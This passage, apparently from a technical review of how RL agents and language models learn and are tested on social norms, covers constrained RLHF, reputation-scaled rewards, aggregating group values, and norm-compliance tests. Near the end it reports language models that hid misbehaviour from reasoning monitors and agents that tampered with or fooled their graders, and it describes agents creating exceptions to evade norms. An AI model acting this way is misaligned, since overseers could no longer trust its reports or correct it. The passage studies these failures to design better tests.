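Ideally, every answer would stay within the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because the limit would have to hold for every possible answer, so researchers limit the expected cost instead. The learned cost can be negative, so very mild answers can offset a very harmful one in the average. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the model meets a limit of zero.

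Another difficulty is that comparisons show only the differences in cost between answers, not where zero lies. Adding 10 to the cost of every answer changes none of the comparisons. To give the limit a meaning, people also have to judge whether individual answers are acceptable.

Several later methods tighten the limit. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the model with a pessimistic version of the limit and then tests its safety. Suppose the test answers have an average cost of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The average is below zero, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about +0.03, so the model would fail a test at this level. The researchers applied the method to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produces safe models with high probability. Such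 a test guards against lucky samples, but a limit on the average would still let mild answers offset a harmful one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2026 method called RAD that instead constrains the whole distribution of costs, which could catch the one answer with a cost of 50.

Other successors to Safe RLHF are simpler or need less computation. Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. SafeDPO, from 2025, replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

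Researchers still use the original objective as a test problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies its algorithm to this objective, using a language model of only 70 million parameters and ready-made reward and cost models.

### A reputation that scales the task reward

*HAVA* ("hybrid approach to value alignment"; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines written rules with learned norms. In each state, the written rules define one set of permitted actions, and a model trained on recordings defines another. If the agent picks an action that breaks the written rules, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. The agent can break the learned norms, but this lowers its reputation w, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its task reward.

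To update the reputation, the system measures the distance d from the chosen action to the nearest action that each source allows. It converts each distance into a compliance score,

$$\mathrm{al}(d)=\max\Big(\frac{\tau-d}{\tau},\,0\Big)$$

where τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. Let m be the lower of the two scores. The next reputation is

$$w_{t+1}=\min\big(w_t+\alpha(e^{w_t}-1)+0.001,\;m_t\big)$$

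In this formula α is not a budget but the speed at which the system forgives past violations. A serious violation reduces the reputation to zero at once, while recovery starts slowly and then accelerates. With α = 10, four compliant actions raise it from 0 to 0.001, 0.012, 0.13 and finally 1. The agent then receives

$$R'=\begin{cases}w_{t+1}\,r_t & \text{if } r_t\ge 0\\ (2-w_{t+1})\,r_t & \text{if } r_t<0\end{cases}$$

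so with no reputation it earns nothing for success and pays double for every cost. The agent also observes its own reputation, since its future rewards depend on it.

Because the reputation multiplies the task reward, scaling that reward up by ten has no effect on which policy is best. The designer has to choose α instead. Varys and colleagues illustrate the choice with a small grid, where an agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every other step. A learned norm tells it to keep off the lawn. They compare the discounted returns of three routes:

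| α | Steps to recover from 0 to 1 | Shortest route, over the lawn | Longer route, partly over the lawn | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

With α = 10, the agent regains its full reputation just as it arrives, so the shortest route is best. With α = 5, its reputation is only 0.26 at the goal, and the return drops from 86 to 15. The longer route stays best until α falls to about 1.2. The return lost by walking on the grass thus depends mainly on how soon afterwards the reward arrives. A hospital robot that pushed through a queue might lose very little reward if it did so at the start of a long trip, but could lose nearly all of it just outside the ward.

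Varys and colleagues conclude that the route around the lawn is always best once α is 1.2 or lower. But they compare only three routes, and an agent could also cut across the lawn and wait for its reputation to recover before entering the goal. With α = 1, it could step back and forth on permitted squares and enter the goal on its twelfth move with its reputation restored. By their formulas, this would earn about 70, compared with 67 for going around. Lowering α to 0.5 would remove the incentive, because recovery would take 15 steps and the agent would lose more reward by waiting than it saved by taking the short cut.

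In a second experiment, a car had to cross a busy junction in a traffic simulator and earned rewards for progress and speed. The written rules covered the speed limit and the right of way, and the learned norms covered how drivers usually accelerate and brake. Varys and colleagues trained the norm model on simulated drivers, which they call "human", and set τ to 1 km/h.

| Driver | Steps to cross the junction |
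|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 |
| HAVA, α = 0.1 | 225 |
| HAVA, α = 0.5 or 10 | About 200 |
| Written rules only | 150 |
| Learned norms only | About 160 |

With only the rules, the car accelerated abruptly to get across before it had to wait. With only the learned norms, it accelerated normally but crossed without giving way, because nothing gave right of way priority over smooth driving. The combination did better than either alone, but the car with only learned norms also lacked the filter that replaces forbidden actions, so its failure doesn't show that learned norms would be unsafe behind such a filter.

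Varys and colleagues also compared HAVA's driving with that of the simulated drivers using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is used to detect differences between two distributions. They got p = 0.42 and describe the two as statistically indistinguishable, but failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. To show that the two are equivalent, they would have to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then show that the real one is smaller. The test did detect the much larger differences between the simulated drivers and the other two cars. HAVA's speed differed from the simulated drivers' by 0.8 km/h on average, which is better evidence of similarity. However, they tried three values of α and ran the test on the one that looked most human.

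HAVA accepts any recorded behaviour that the rules allow, so it can learn bad manners along with good ones. It also penalises the agent when the rules and the recorded behaviour conflict. If staff always run in a corridor where the rules forbid running, a robot that walks will lose reputation for obeying the rules and may learn to avoid the corridor.

Each method asks the designer for a different kind of decision, which largely determines where it is useful:

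| Method | What the designer decides | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Which objective comes first | The agent can always comply with certainty | Any unavoidable risk stops the task |
| Ranking with a margin | The order, and how small a difference to ignore | Risks are small or estimates are noisy | Margins can add up over many steps |
| Penalties with automata | The written norms, and how strictly to rank them | Norms have triggers, deadlines or exceptions | Something must detect the relevant events, and the search is slow |
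| Limit on expected cost | How many breaches are acceptable on average | People can count breaches and tolerate a few | A good average can hide very bad episodes |
| Reputation | How fast to forgive | Firm written rules exist alongside learned customs, and rewards arrive steadily | The agent may break a norm and wait for forgiveness |

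## When members of a society disagree

Designers have to decide how far the norm should restrict the robot, whether they use a weight, a limit or a reputation, and the people who share its corridors may disagree. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that most technical discussion of alignment concerns one person and one agent, and they call for serious thought about aligning machines with whole societies. MORAL can learn from experts who follow different norms, but it produces one set of weights for everybody.

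### Disagreement about meaning and about importance

Suppose the robot slips through a gap in the queue without making anyone step back. A nurse may think that it respected the queue, while a patient feels that it pushed in, because they disagree about what the norm means. On another trip, the robot displaces two people to save a minute. Both agree that it broke the norm, but they disagree about how much the norm matters, so the nurse thinks the minute was worth it and the patient does not.

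Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model what a value means separately from how important it is to each person. A value's meaning in a particular setting, called its grounding, is represented by a reward that scores how well behaviour serves the value. A person's value system is a list of weights showing how important each value is to them.

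A designer has to settle what each value means before comparing the weights people give it. If nurses count only people who have to step back and patients count every gap the robot slips through, a weight of 2 means something different in each group. Weights can also be hard to infer from choices. One of the paper's two tests uses a simulated road network inspired by Shanghai's, where correlations between the values complicate the learning. For example, if the quickest road is usually also the safest, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether she cares about speed or safety.

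### Why averaging can fail

Suppose nurses and patients agree on what the norm means, so that the norm return loses one point for each person displaced. With a task weight of 1, the nurses give the norm a weight of 0.5 and the patients give it 2.5. The designer averages these weights and gets 1.5. The robot also has a new option, a slightly slower path through a thin part of the queue that displaces only one person.

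| Route | Task and norm returns | Nurses' score | Patients' score | Score with the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the queue | 10, −2 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Through the thin part | 9, −1 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Around the queue | 7, 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The robot now goes through the thin part of the queue, which is neither group's first choice. If the scores fully describe what people want, this is a reasonable compromise, because each group prefers it to the other group's favourite. The average weight selects the route with the highest combined score, so the two groups cannot both rank it last. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) traces the idea of maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

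But suppose the designer estimated the weights from comparisons of the two original routes, and those weights misrepresent what the groups care about. The nurses need the medicine before the ward round starts, and only the route straight through the queue is fast enough. The patients object to any pushing in, whether it displaces one person or two. The nurses rank the route through the thin part of the queue last, because the medicine arrives late and someone still loses their place. The patients also rank it last, because the robot pushes in and the medicine takes longer than it would on the direct route. A robot using the average weight therefore takes the route that both groups like least. More comparisons could reveal the problem, but no weighted sum of these two returns can represent the nurses' deadline.

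### Learning the groups and their weights

A designer can avoid averaging by finding out which groups exist and training a policy for each. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm that learns a single meaning for each value and several sets of weights. The designer first names the values, such as safety and comfort. The algorithm then works as follows:

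1. Show people pairs of recorded episodes. For each pair, ask which episode serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. They may also call it a tie.
2. Train one reward network per value on everyone's answers about that value. Together, these networks form a reward vector that the whole society shares.
3. Assign each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences.
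4. Adjust the reward networks and each group's weights to predict the answers better, then repeat steps 3 and 4. Merge any groups whose weights are nearly the same.
5. Train the agent on the current rewards and weights, record new episodes, ask a random selection of people about them, and return to step 3.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to sort data into groups while estimating what each group is like. In step 4, the algorithm gives priority to the answers about single values. Otherwise it could distort the meaning of "safety" to improve its predictions of people's overall preferences. The agent uses one network that takes a list of weights as input, so giving it a group's weights produces that group's policy.

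The researchers judge the result with three measures, all based on discordance, the share of episode pairs that two rankings order differently.

- Representativeness is 1 minus the average discordance between each person's overall preferences and those of their group. If three people disagree with their groups on 2, 4 and 9 pairs out of 100, it is 0.95.
- Coherence is 1 minus the average discordance between each person's view of what a value means and the learned reward for that value.
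- Conciseness is the discordance between the two most similar groups. If it is 0.05, those groups disagree on only 5 pairs out of 100, and a designer might ask whether they need to be separate.

Representativeness and conciseness pull in opposite directions. Giving everyone their own group would represent them all very well, but many of the groups would be almost identical. The algorithm therefore aims for a low value of

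$$\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}}$$

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated societies. In the first, 15 agents with five different sets of weights judged how firefighters should act in a burning building. The values were professionalism, which means following best practice, and proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. In the second, 28 agents with 14 sets of weights judged a car that had to reach its destination, respect pedestrians and avoid bumpy roads. The comparison method was an existing algorithm for multi-objective learning from preferences. It doesn't form groups, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each agent to the best match. These are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds:

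| Measure | Firefighters: new method | Firefighters: existing method | Cars: new method | Cars: existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| Coherence, averaged over the values | 0.959 | 0.892 | 0.839 | 0.761 |
| Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

For the firefighters, the new method mispredicted 3.2% of overall preferences, compared with 7.8% for the existing one. The new method found four or five groups in every run, while the existing method typically used only two. The improvement for cars was much smaller. Representativeness differed by 0.018, and each method's results had a standard deviation of 0.013 between runs. The new method also got about a quarter of the judgements about comfort wrong.

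An earlier version of the algorithm, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, shows why step 5 matters. In the firefighter test, its representativeness was 0.915, almost the same as the existing method's, but policies trained on its rewards were incompetent. The learned rewards could rank the recorded episodes but failed on behaviour that newly trained agents tried. Even with the full algorithm, fewer than half of the firefighter groups' policies were exactly on the true Pareto front, although most came close.

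The tests leave out much of what makes disagreement difficult. The method assumes people nearly agree on what each value means, and the simulated agents all used the same true rewards. The experiments therefore show how to handle disagreement about how important each value is, but they don't test disagreement about what the values mean. The researchers also named the values in advance, and each agent's preferences followed a weighted sum, so no agent had a deadline like the nurses'. The ten runs in each test used the same data, so they measure how stable the training is, not how well the method would work for other societies.

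The number of questions is a further obstacle. With the settings the researchers list, 11 agents in the firefighter test each judge 300 pairs every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That comes to about 1.3 million pairwise judgements, each with three answers, from a society of 15. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will need fewer queries.

### Language models for differing groups

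Language models are well suited to trying separate policies because they can give two users different answers to the same question. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical approach, in which developers train a reward model for each objective, combine the reward models in a weighted sum, and fine-tune the language model on the result. But a group with different weights needs its own training run and copy of the model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that there are usually many more possible preferences than objectives. Developers can save money by training once per objective and combining the trained models, or by training a single model that takes the weights as an input.

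A single model normally learns to maximise its average reward over many possible weights, so it can do well on average but poorly on an unusual set of weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes an adversarial distribution of training preferences. Adversarial approaches generally shift training towards cases where a model does poorly.

Developers can also give some objectives a guaranteed minimum. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one main objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds, and learns directly from pairwise preferences. Its 1.3-billion-parameter language models earned higher rewards than the baselines and performed better across the objectives overall in the Pareto sense. However, the objectives in such work are typically qualities like helpfulness and harmlessness. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable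 and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that adjustable trade-offs support fairer service to groups with different priorities, but someone still has to find out what weights each group would choose.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims for models that serve people who disagree. Under Overton pluralism, an answer presents the range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts the view of a particular person or group on request. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do. According to the paper, developers must also state whose preferences define success, because a model can match a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. For example, if 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group would answer yes to a question, a model that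 answers yes half the time to everyone matches the population but misrepresents both groups. A model given a label such as "elderly patient" can also rely on a stereotype instead of anything such patients have said.

A hospital robot can use one policy on the children's ward and another in the laboratory if people in the two places want different things. But when nurses and patients in the same corridor want it to take different routes, it can take only one at a time, and that route affects everyone there.

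### Voting on one policy

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) studies how an agent can act on several ethical theories at once. Each theory scores actions on its own scale and has a credence, the probability the designer assigns to its being right. Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to be proportional to its credence, whatever its units. Multiplying the scores by the credences and adding them up would not achieve this, because a theory with larger scores would have more influence at the same credence.

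The queue example has the same problem with units. Nurses with weights of 1 and 0.5 make the same choices as nurses with weights of 2 and 1. If the designer rescales each group's weights to add up to one before averaging, the norm counts 1.1 times as much as the task instead of 1.5 times, even though each group's preferences are unchanged.

In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode and spends it for or against actions. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory learns to vote in the way that serves it best. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing:

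| Theory | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology, which counts only harm the agent causes | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting practically never chose switching, even when the credences were close and switching looks like a good compromise. Each theory put its whole voting budget on its favourite action, and the theory with the higher credence won. For the same reason, the number of people on the track made no difference in a simpler version with only two options. The number mattered when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, because the theories then had a reason to save votes for a more important decision.

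Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating each theory's vote from its scores. The vote of theory i for action a is

$$\text{vote}_i(a)=\frac{q_i(a)-m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where qᵢ(a) is the total future score the theory expects from the action, and mᵢ is the average of these scores over the available actions. As in Nash voting, the agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. The divisor σᵢ measures how much the theory's scores typically vary between actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. A theory's vote is therefore weak when little is at stake for it and strong when a lot is.

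In a simplified version of the three-way problem, with a single decision in which X is always 10, utilitarianism's votes are 0.83 for pushing, 0.58 for switching and −1.41 for doing nothing, while deontology's are −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. Switching wins when the credences are equal, and more generally when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents also chose to switch when the credences were fairly similar.

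The weakness of variance voting is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the two-option problem, which utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory would choose it, but its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. If X is always 10, the credence needed for switching rises from 50% to 77%. The score of −300 takes up so much of utilitarianism's vote that little is left for the choice between switching and doing nothing. Nash voting did not have this problem in the test. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that if a deterministic rule never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, and never lets an irrelevant option change the result, it must let one voter decide everything.

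A hospital could apply variance voting to groups instead of theories, replacing each credence with the group's share of the people affected. The calculation stays the same, but its justification changes. A theory with a credence of 10% is probably wrong, whereas a group that makes up 10% of the people in the corridor may have a valid complaint, and variance voting would still give it a tenth of the total weight. Once the divisors are fixed, variance voting is also a weighted sum, so it too can miss compromises that no weighted sum selects.

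### Other ways to share a corridor

Designers can also learn a score for each group and combine the scores with a welfare function, a formula for how well a policy serves everyone together. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) stresses that learning the scores is a statistical task, while choosing the function is a normative one. In the queue example, the route through the thin part of the queue has the highest total score, 15 against 14 for the other routes. Maximising the worse-off group's score instead sends the robot around the queue, because both groups then get 7.

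*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of functions, the generalised p-means, that covers both rules and those in between:

$$M_p=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here uᵢ is the score of group i and N is the number of groups. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. The robot goes through the thin part of the queue when p is above about −7.8 and around the queue when p is lower. Few nurses or patients could say what p should be, so it is better to show them the routes that different values produce.

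All these functions rely on scores that are comparable between groups, which rankings do not require. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting methods such as approval voting and the Borda count to whole policies. Because there are too many policies to list on a ballot, the paper measures sets of policies by volume, in a space that describes how often each policy takes each action in each state.

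With only three routes, an ordinary Borda count is enough. Each group gives two points to its favourite route, one to the next and none to the last. If the nurses have their deadline and the patients object to any pushing in, going through the queue and going around it get three points each, and the thin part gets none. This eliminates the route chosen using the average weight. The hospital has to break the tie between the other two in some other way, perhaps by allowing the robot through only with medicine needed before the ward round.

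### When the majority is wrong

A policy that accurately reflects everyone's views may still be unjust. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that we cannot work out what ought to happen just by studying what people do or believe, because they may be mistaken. Some people want to harm others or restrict how they live. Others expect little because they have never been offered more, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Oppressive practices can also have wide support within a society.

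Suppose most people in the hospital expect cleaners to step aside for the robot, and the cleaners are so used to this that they say they don't mind. An algorithm could then reach perfect representativeness and coherence, and the robot would still make the cleaners step aside. Better data about people's current preferences would not help, because the data are already accurate. Unjust sanctions raise the same difficulty, except that here even the people who lose out appear to agree.

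One reply is that following a community's norms is still prudent. Gabriel accepts that shared values help people cooperate, and that aligning a machine with them would often keep it from serving malicious goals. If designers instead replaced the community's norms with the moral theory they considered correct, they would be imposing their views on people who reasonably disagree. Prudence is a good reason to begin with existing norms, but it doesn't show that any particular norm is fair.

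Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them. The first is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights. These could set limits that no local majority may override. A right to be free from violence has wide support but would rarely help a robot decide how to treat a queue, while more demanding rights offer more guidance but have less support. People may also agree on a word such as "fairness" but, again, disagree about what it means.

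The second comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be a doctor, a patient or a cleaner would have little reason to accept a rule that always makes cleaners step aside. Gabriel suggests that people in this position might favour principles that protect the worst off, which would support sending the robot around the queue. But people can disagree about the outcome of this thought experiment.

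The third approach is to let people discuss the principles and vote on them. A vote can give a decision legitimacy because people have actually endorsed it. But the result can depend on who may vote and by which method, as it did for the three routes. A vote can also be unjust if cleaners are few or the hospital doesn't ask them. Gabriel suggests combining the approaches, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices that we now reject. For the hospital, this means checking learned norms against basic rights before the robot follows them, and giving cleaners a way to challenge those norms afterwards.

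## Checking that the agent has learned the norm

Once the hospital has settled how the robot should treat a queue, someone has to find out whether the robot behaves that way. Clean trips through the training corridor are weak evidence, since the robot may just be keeping to the left-hand wall. A better test gives the robot plenty of chances to fail:

1. Define a violation before looking at any results.
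2. Record the task return and the violations separately for each episode.
3. Run the same episodes with an agent that has only the task reward, with one that does nothing, and with people.
4. Move to situations that were not part of the training.
5. Raise the reward for breaking the norm step by step.
6. Set up situations where the robot cannot follow every norm.
7. Check whether the robot brings about exceptions to the norm, or exploits errors in the model that judges it.
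8. Repeat the tests after any further training, and at intervals once the robot is at work.

### Scores and baselines

A combined score can hide whether the robot displaces people, which is what the hospital wants to know. With a norm weight of 2, a robot that earns a task reward of 10 and displaces one person per trip has the same total as one that earns 8 and displaces nobody.

The task-only agent shows whether the test gives an agent any reason to break the norm. Singh and colleagues' task-only agent killed animals in nearly every episode, so a low count from another agent was evidence that it had learned the norm. If the task-only robot never pushes into a queue, perhaps because no queue stands on a short route, the same behaviour from another robot doesn't show that it has learned the norm. The idle agent never pushes in either, so the test must also check that the robot delivers its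 medicine.

Human behaviour is the natural standard for a norm, so Varys and colleagues compared their car with simulated drivers. But Alcaraz cites a study showing that people do not expect humans and machines to meet the same moral standards. Patients may not forgive a robot for something they would forgive in a porter with a heavy trolley, so the hospital should also ask patients what they would accept from a robot.

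*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) derives a single number for the gap between an agent and people. In its model, agents multiply when people reward their actions and vanish when people don't. The number is the growth an agent loses, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often people reward each action and how often the agent takes it, averaged over situations.

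This average can also mislead. Suppose half the test errands are routine, where people never approve of pushing in, and half are urgent, where they approve 80% of the time. Robot A pushes in on 5% of routine errands and 80% of urgent ones, and its divergence is 0.03. Robot B never pushes in on routine errands but does so on 50% of urgent ones, and its divergence is 0.10. A has the better score, although only A pushes in on routine errands, which people never approve of. The hospital should therefore look at each kind of errand separately.

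Matching people's frequencies is also an odd target for a single robot. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, the environment rewards the task action 80% of the time. An agent that matches this rate is rewarded 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one that always takes the task action is rewarded 80% of the time. Matching does better in their model because all the copies of an agent face the same situation, so a population that always takes the same action dies out the first time that action is wrong.

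### How many clean trips are enough?

Suppose the robot breaks the norm with probability p on each trip, independently of the other trips. The chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that n clean trips leave open at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Trips without a violation | Rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
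| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A robot with a violation rate of 0.3% that makes 200 trips a day would push in about four times a week. One violation in 1,000 trips raises the upper limit on the rate to about 0.47%. Small tests are also weak evidence that a robot does better than people. The porters pushed in on 2% of their trips, and a robot with the same rate would have a 13% chance of completing 100 trips without a violation.

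The upper limit on the violation rate depends on how many chances the robot had to break the norm. If a queue forms on one trip in ten, 1,000 trips contain only about 100 chances to push in, and the limit per queue is 3%. The trips also have to be independent. If the robot always acts the same way in the same layout, replaying 20 layouts 50 times each amounts to only 20 tests, which leaves a rate of 14% possible. All of these trips also test a single trained robot, and training it again with a different random seed can produce a robot that behaves differently.

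### New places, higher stakes and conflicting norms

Testing the agent on a new layout is a weaker check than testing it in a new kind of situation. Peschl and colleagues scattered the lost people at random over the grid in each episode, so their agent could not memorise where to go. But every grid contained the same kinds of objects and the same six people, and MORAL's trial with hostile answers changed the feedback rather than the setting. For the hospital robot, testers could move the queue to the right-hand wall, bend it round a corner, or fill it with people in wheelchairs. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to identify.

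Raising the stakes shows whether the robot has learned a limit or a price. A fixed weight gives way once the task pays enough, but the change can be gradual. Brennan and colleagues' fixed-weight agent uses a logistic function to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose the norm takes 6 points off the score for pushing in. The robot then behaves as follows:

| Extra task return for pushing in | Chance of pushing in |
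|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 9 | 95% |
| 12 | 99.8% |

In the original corridor, where the extra return is 3, testers would see about five violations in 100 trips and might attribute them to noise. A robot with a working hard limit would have close to zero violations in every row.

The tester has to distinguish a larger reward from a better reason to skip the queue. Doubling the reward for speed on a linen delivery changes nothing for the people in the queue, so the robot should still wait. Replacing the linen with blood for an operation does change what they would accept, so a robot that still waits may have learned the norm incorrectly. A robot that receives only the reward and no information about the errand can't tell the two cases apart, and this test will reveal that.

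Norms can also conflict. Alcaraz mentions a self-driving car that must not cross a solid line but finds an obstacle in its lane. In the hospital, the only way around a queue might lead through a ward where patients are asleep. Testers should ask people beforehand which norm the robot should break in such a case, then count violations of both norms and check that the robot committed no more than it had to. They should also check how each episode ended, since an agent can avoid contradictory norms by ending the episode early, as Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man agent apparently did.

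### Norm avoidance

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, people in some places were allowed outside to walk a dog, and dog adoptions rose worldwide. Alcaraz attributes this partly to people who wanted a way around the restrictions. They made themselves exempt from the rule without breaking it. He calls this norm avoidance and found it while testing his own agents.

Suppose the hospital lets the robot pass a queue if its medicine is due within five minutes. A robot that wants the short route can wait in the pharmacy until the medicine is nearly due, then drive through the queue. Its violation count stays at zero. To see why, let C be −1 when the robot does what the norm forbids and 0 otherwise, and let D be −1 when an exception has switched the norm off and 0 otherwise. Alcaraz counts violations with

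$$V=\min(0,\;C-D)$$

For the robot that waited, C and D are both −1, so V is 0. A robot that pushes in when no exception applies has C = −1 and D = 0, so V is −1.

Alcaraz accepts two excuses for using an exception, so not every use counts as avoidance. Either something other than the agent caused the exception and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal, or the agent caused the exception while properly pursuing another goal that it could not reach otherwise. For example, someone who already had a dog before the lockdown did nothing wrong by walking it. Taken literally, Alcaraz's definition requires both excuses, but his examples treat either one as enough.

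His mitigations rank objectives strictly and estimate future violations, exceptions and task reward separately. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The simplest version, Lex, puts avoiding violations first, then avoiding forbidden acts under exceptions the agent is responsible for, and then task reward. Lex-C adds two levels just before the reward, first reaching the goal and then avoiding forbidden acts even when someone else caused the exception. Lex-O is like Lex-C but excuses an agent that caused the exception on the way to another legitimate goal.

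Alcaraz applied them to six small cases:

| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road, but a longer route exists | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A household may buy extra power only if it has used too little of a shared supply | Use the right amount and buy none | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
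| The same household uses less because it shares power with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only when late, and can make itself late by waiting for more passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tram waits at a very busy stop, which serves a second goal | Wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails in the second case because the agent did not put the obstacle there. Driving on the pavement therefore carries no penalty, and the agent chooses by reward alone. When a method rated two paths equally, Alcaraz recorded the worse one, which makes the test stricter. But he built the cases from the same distinctions as the methods, so Lex-O's score of six out of six mainly shows that it works as designed. The right answer to the fourth case is also a matter of opinion, and he suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees with his.

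All six cases are deterministic. In a real corridor, almost every action slightly changes the chance that the medicine will run late, and by Alcaraz's definition any action that doesn't minimise this chance makes the robot responsible. The methods would need to tolerate small increases in the chance, with the same drawbacks that margins have elsewhere. They also miss collusion, because one robot could block a corridor so that another gets an exception, and neither would be responsible for its own exception.

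Alcaraz expects agents that learn from demonstrations not to avoid norms if the demonstrators never do. This is plausible for an agent that copies the demonstrators closely, but less convincing for one that adds a learned norm to a task reward. For example, if porters pass queues only with urgent medicine, the robot can learn that urgency makes passing acceptable. The task reward may then favour dawdling until a delivery becomes urgent, and the recordings contain nothing about dawdling because no porter did this.

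Testers can look for avoidance by counting how often the exception arises. If medicine becomes urgent on 2% of the porters' trips and 15% of the robot's, something is wrong. Testers can then remove the benefit of the exception, for example by opening a second corridor that is just as short. If the robot's rate falls to 2%, it was probably creating the urgency to use the short cut.

### When the robot fools the norm model

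A robot can also gain by exploiting mistakes in its learned norm model. For example, if the model fails to recognise people standing behind a pillar, the robot may start pushing in there. The norm still applies in that spot, so fixing the list of exceptions would not help, because the fault is in the model.

Strong optimisation makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose that every route displaces one person, but the norm model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The robot picks the route with the lowest estimate. With ten routes, that estimate averages 0.23 people. With 100, it averages −0.25, which is impossible for a count of people. The estimate improves as the robot considers more routes, but the robot still displaces one person. If the routes whose displacement the model most underestimates are also the ones that displace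 the most people, a wider search makes the robot's behaviour worse.

Recent evidence suggests that capable systems do find such gaps. In a 2025 experiment described by Brennan and colleagues, Baker and others penalised language models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough optimisation, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Brennan and colleagues also discuss a security test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Neither grader was a model of a social norm learned from demonstrations, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a hospital robot would do this, but they do suggest that a more capable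 optimiser needs a more reliable grader.

The practical check is to have people rate a sample of trips at several points during training. If the norm model's score keeps rising while people's ratings level off or fall, the agent is now only learning to exploit the model. The raters have to see the actual trips, because the test is meant to check the model's scores.

### Tests on capable agents

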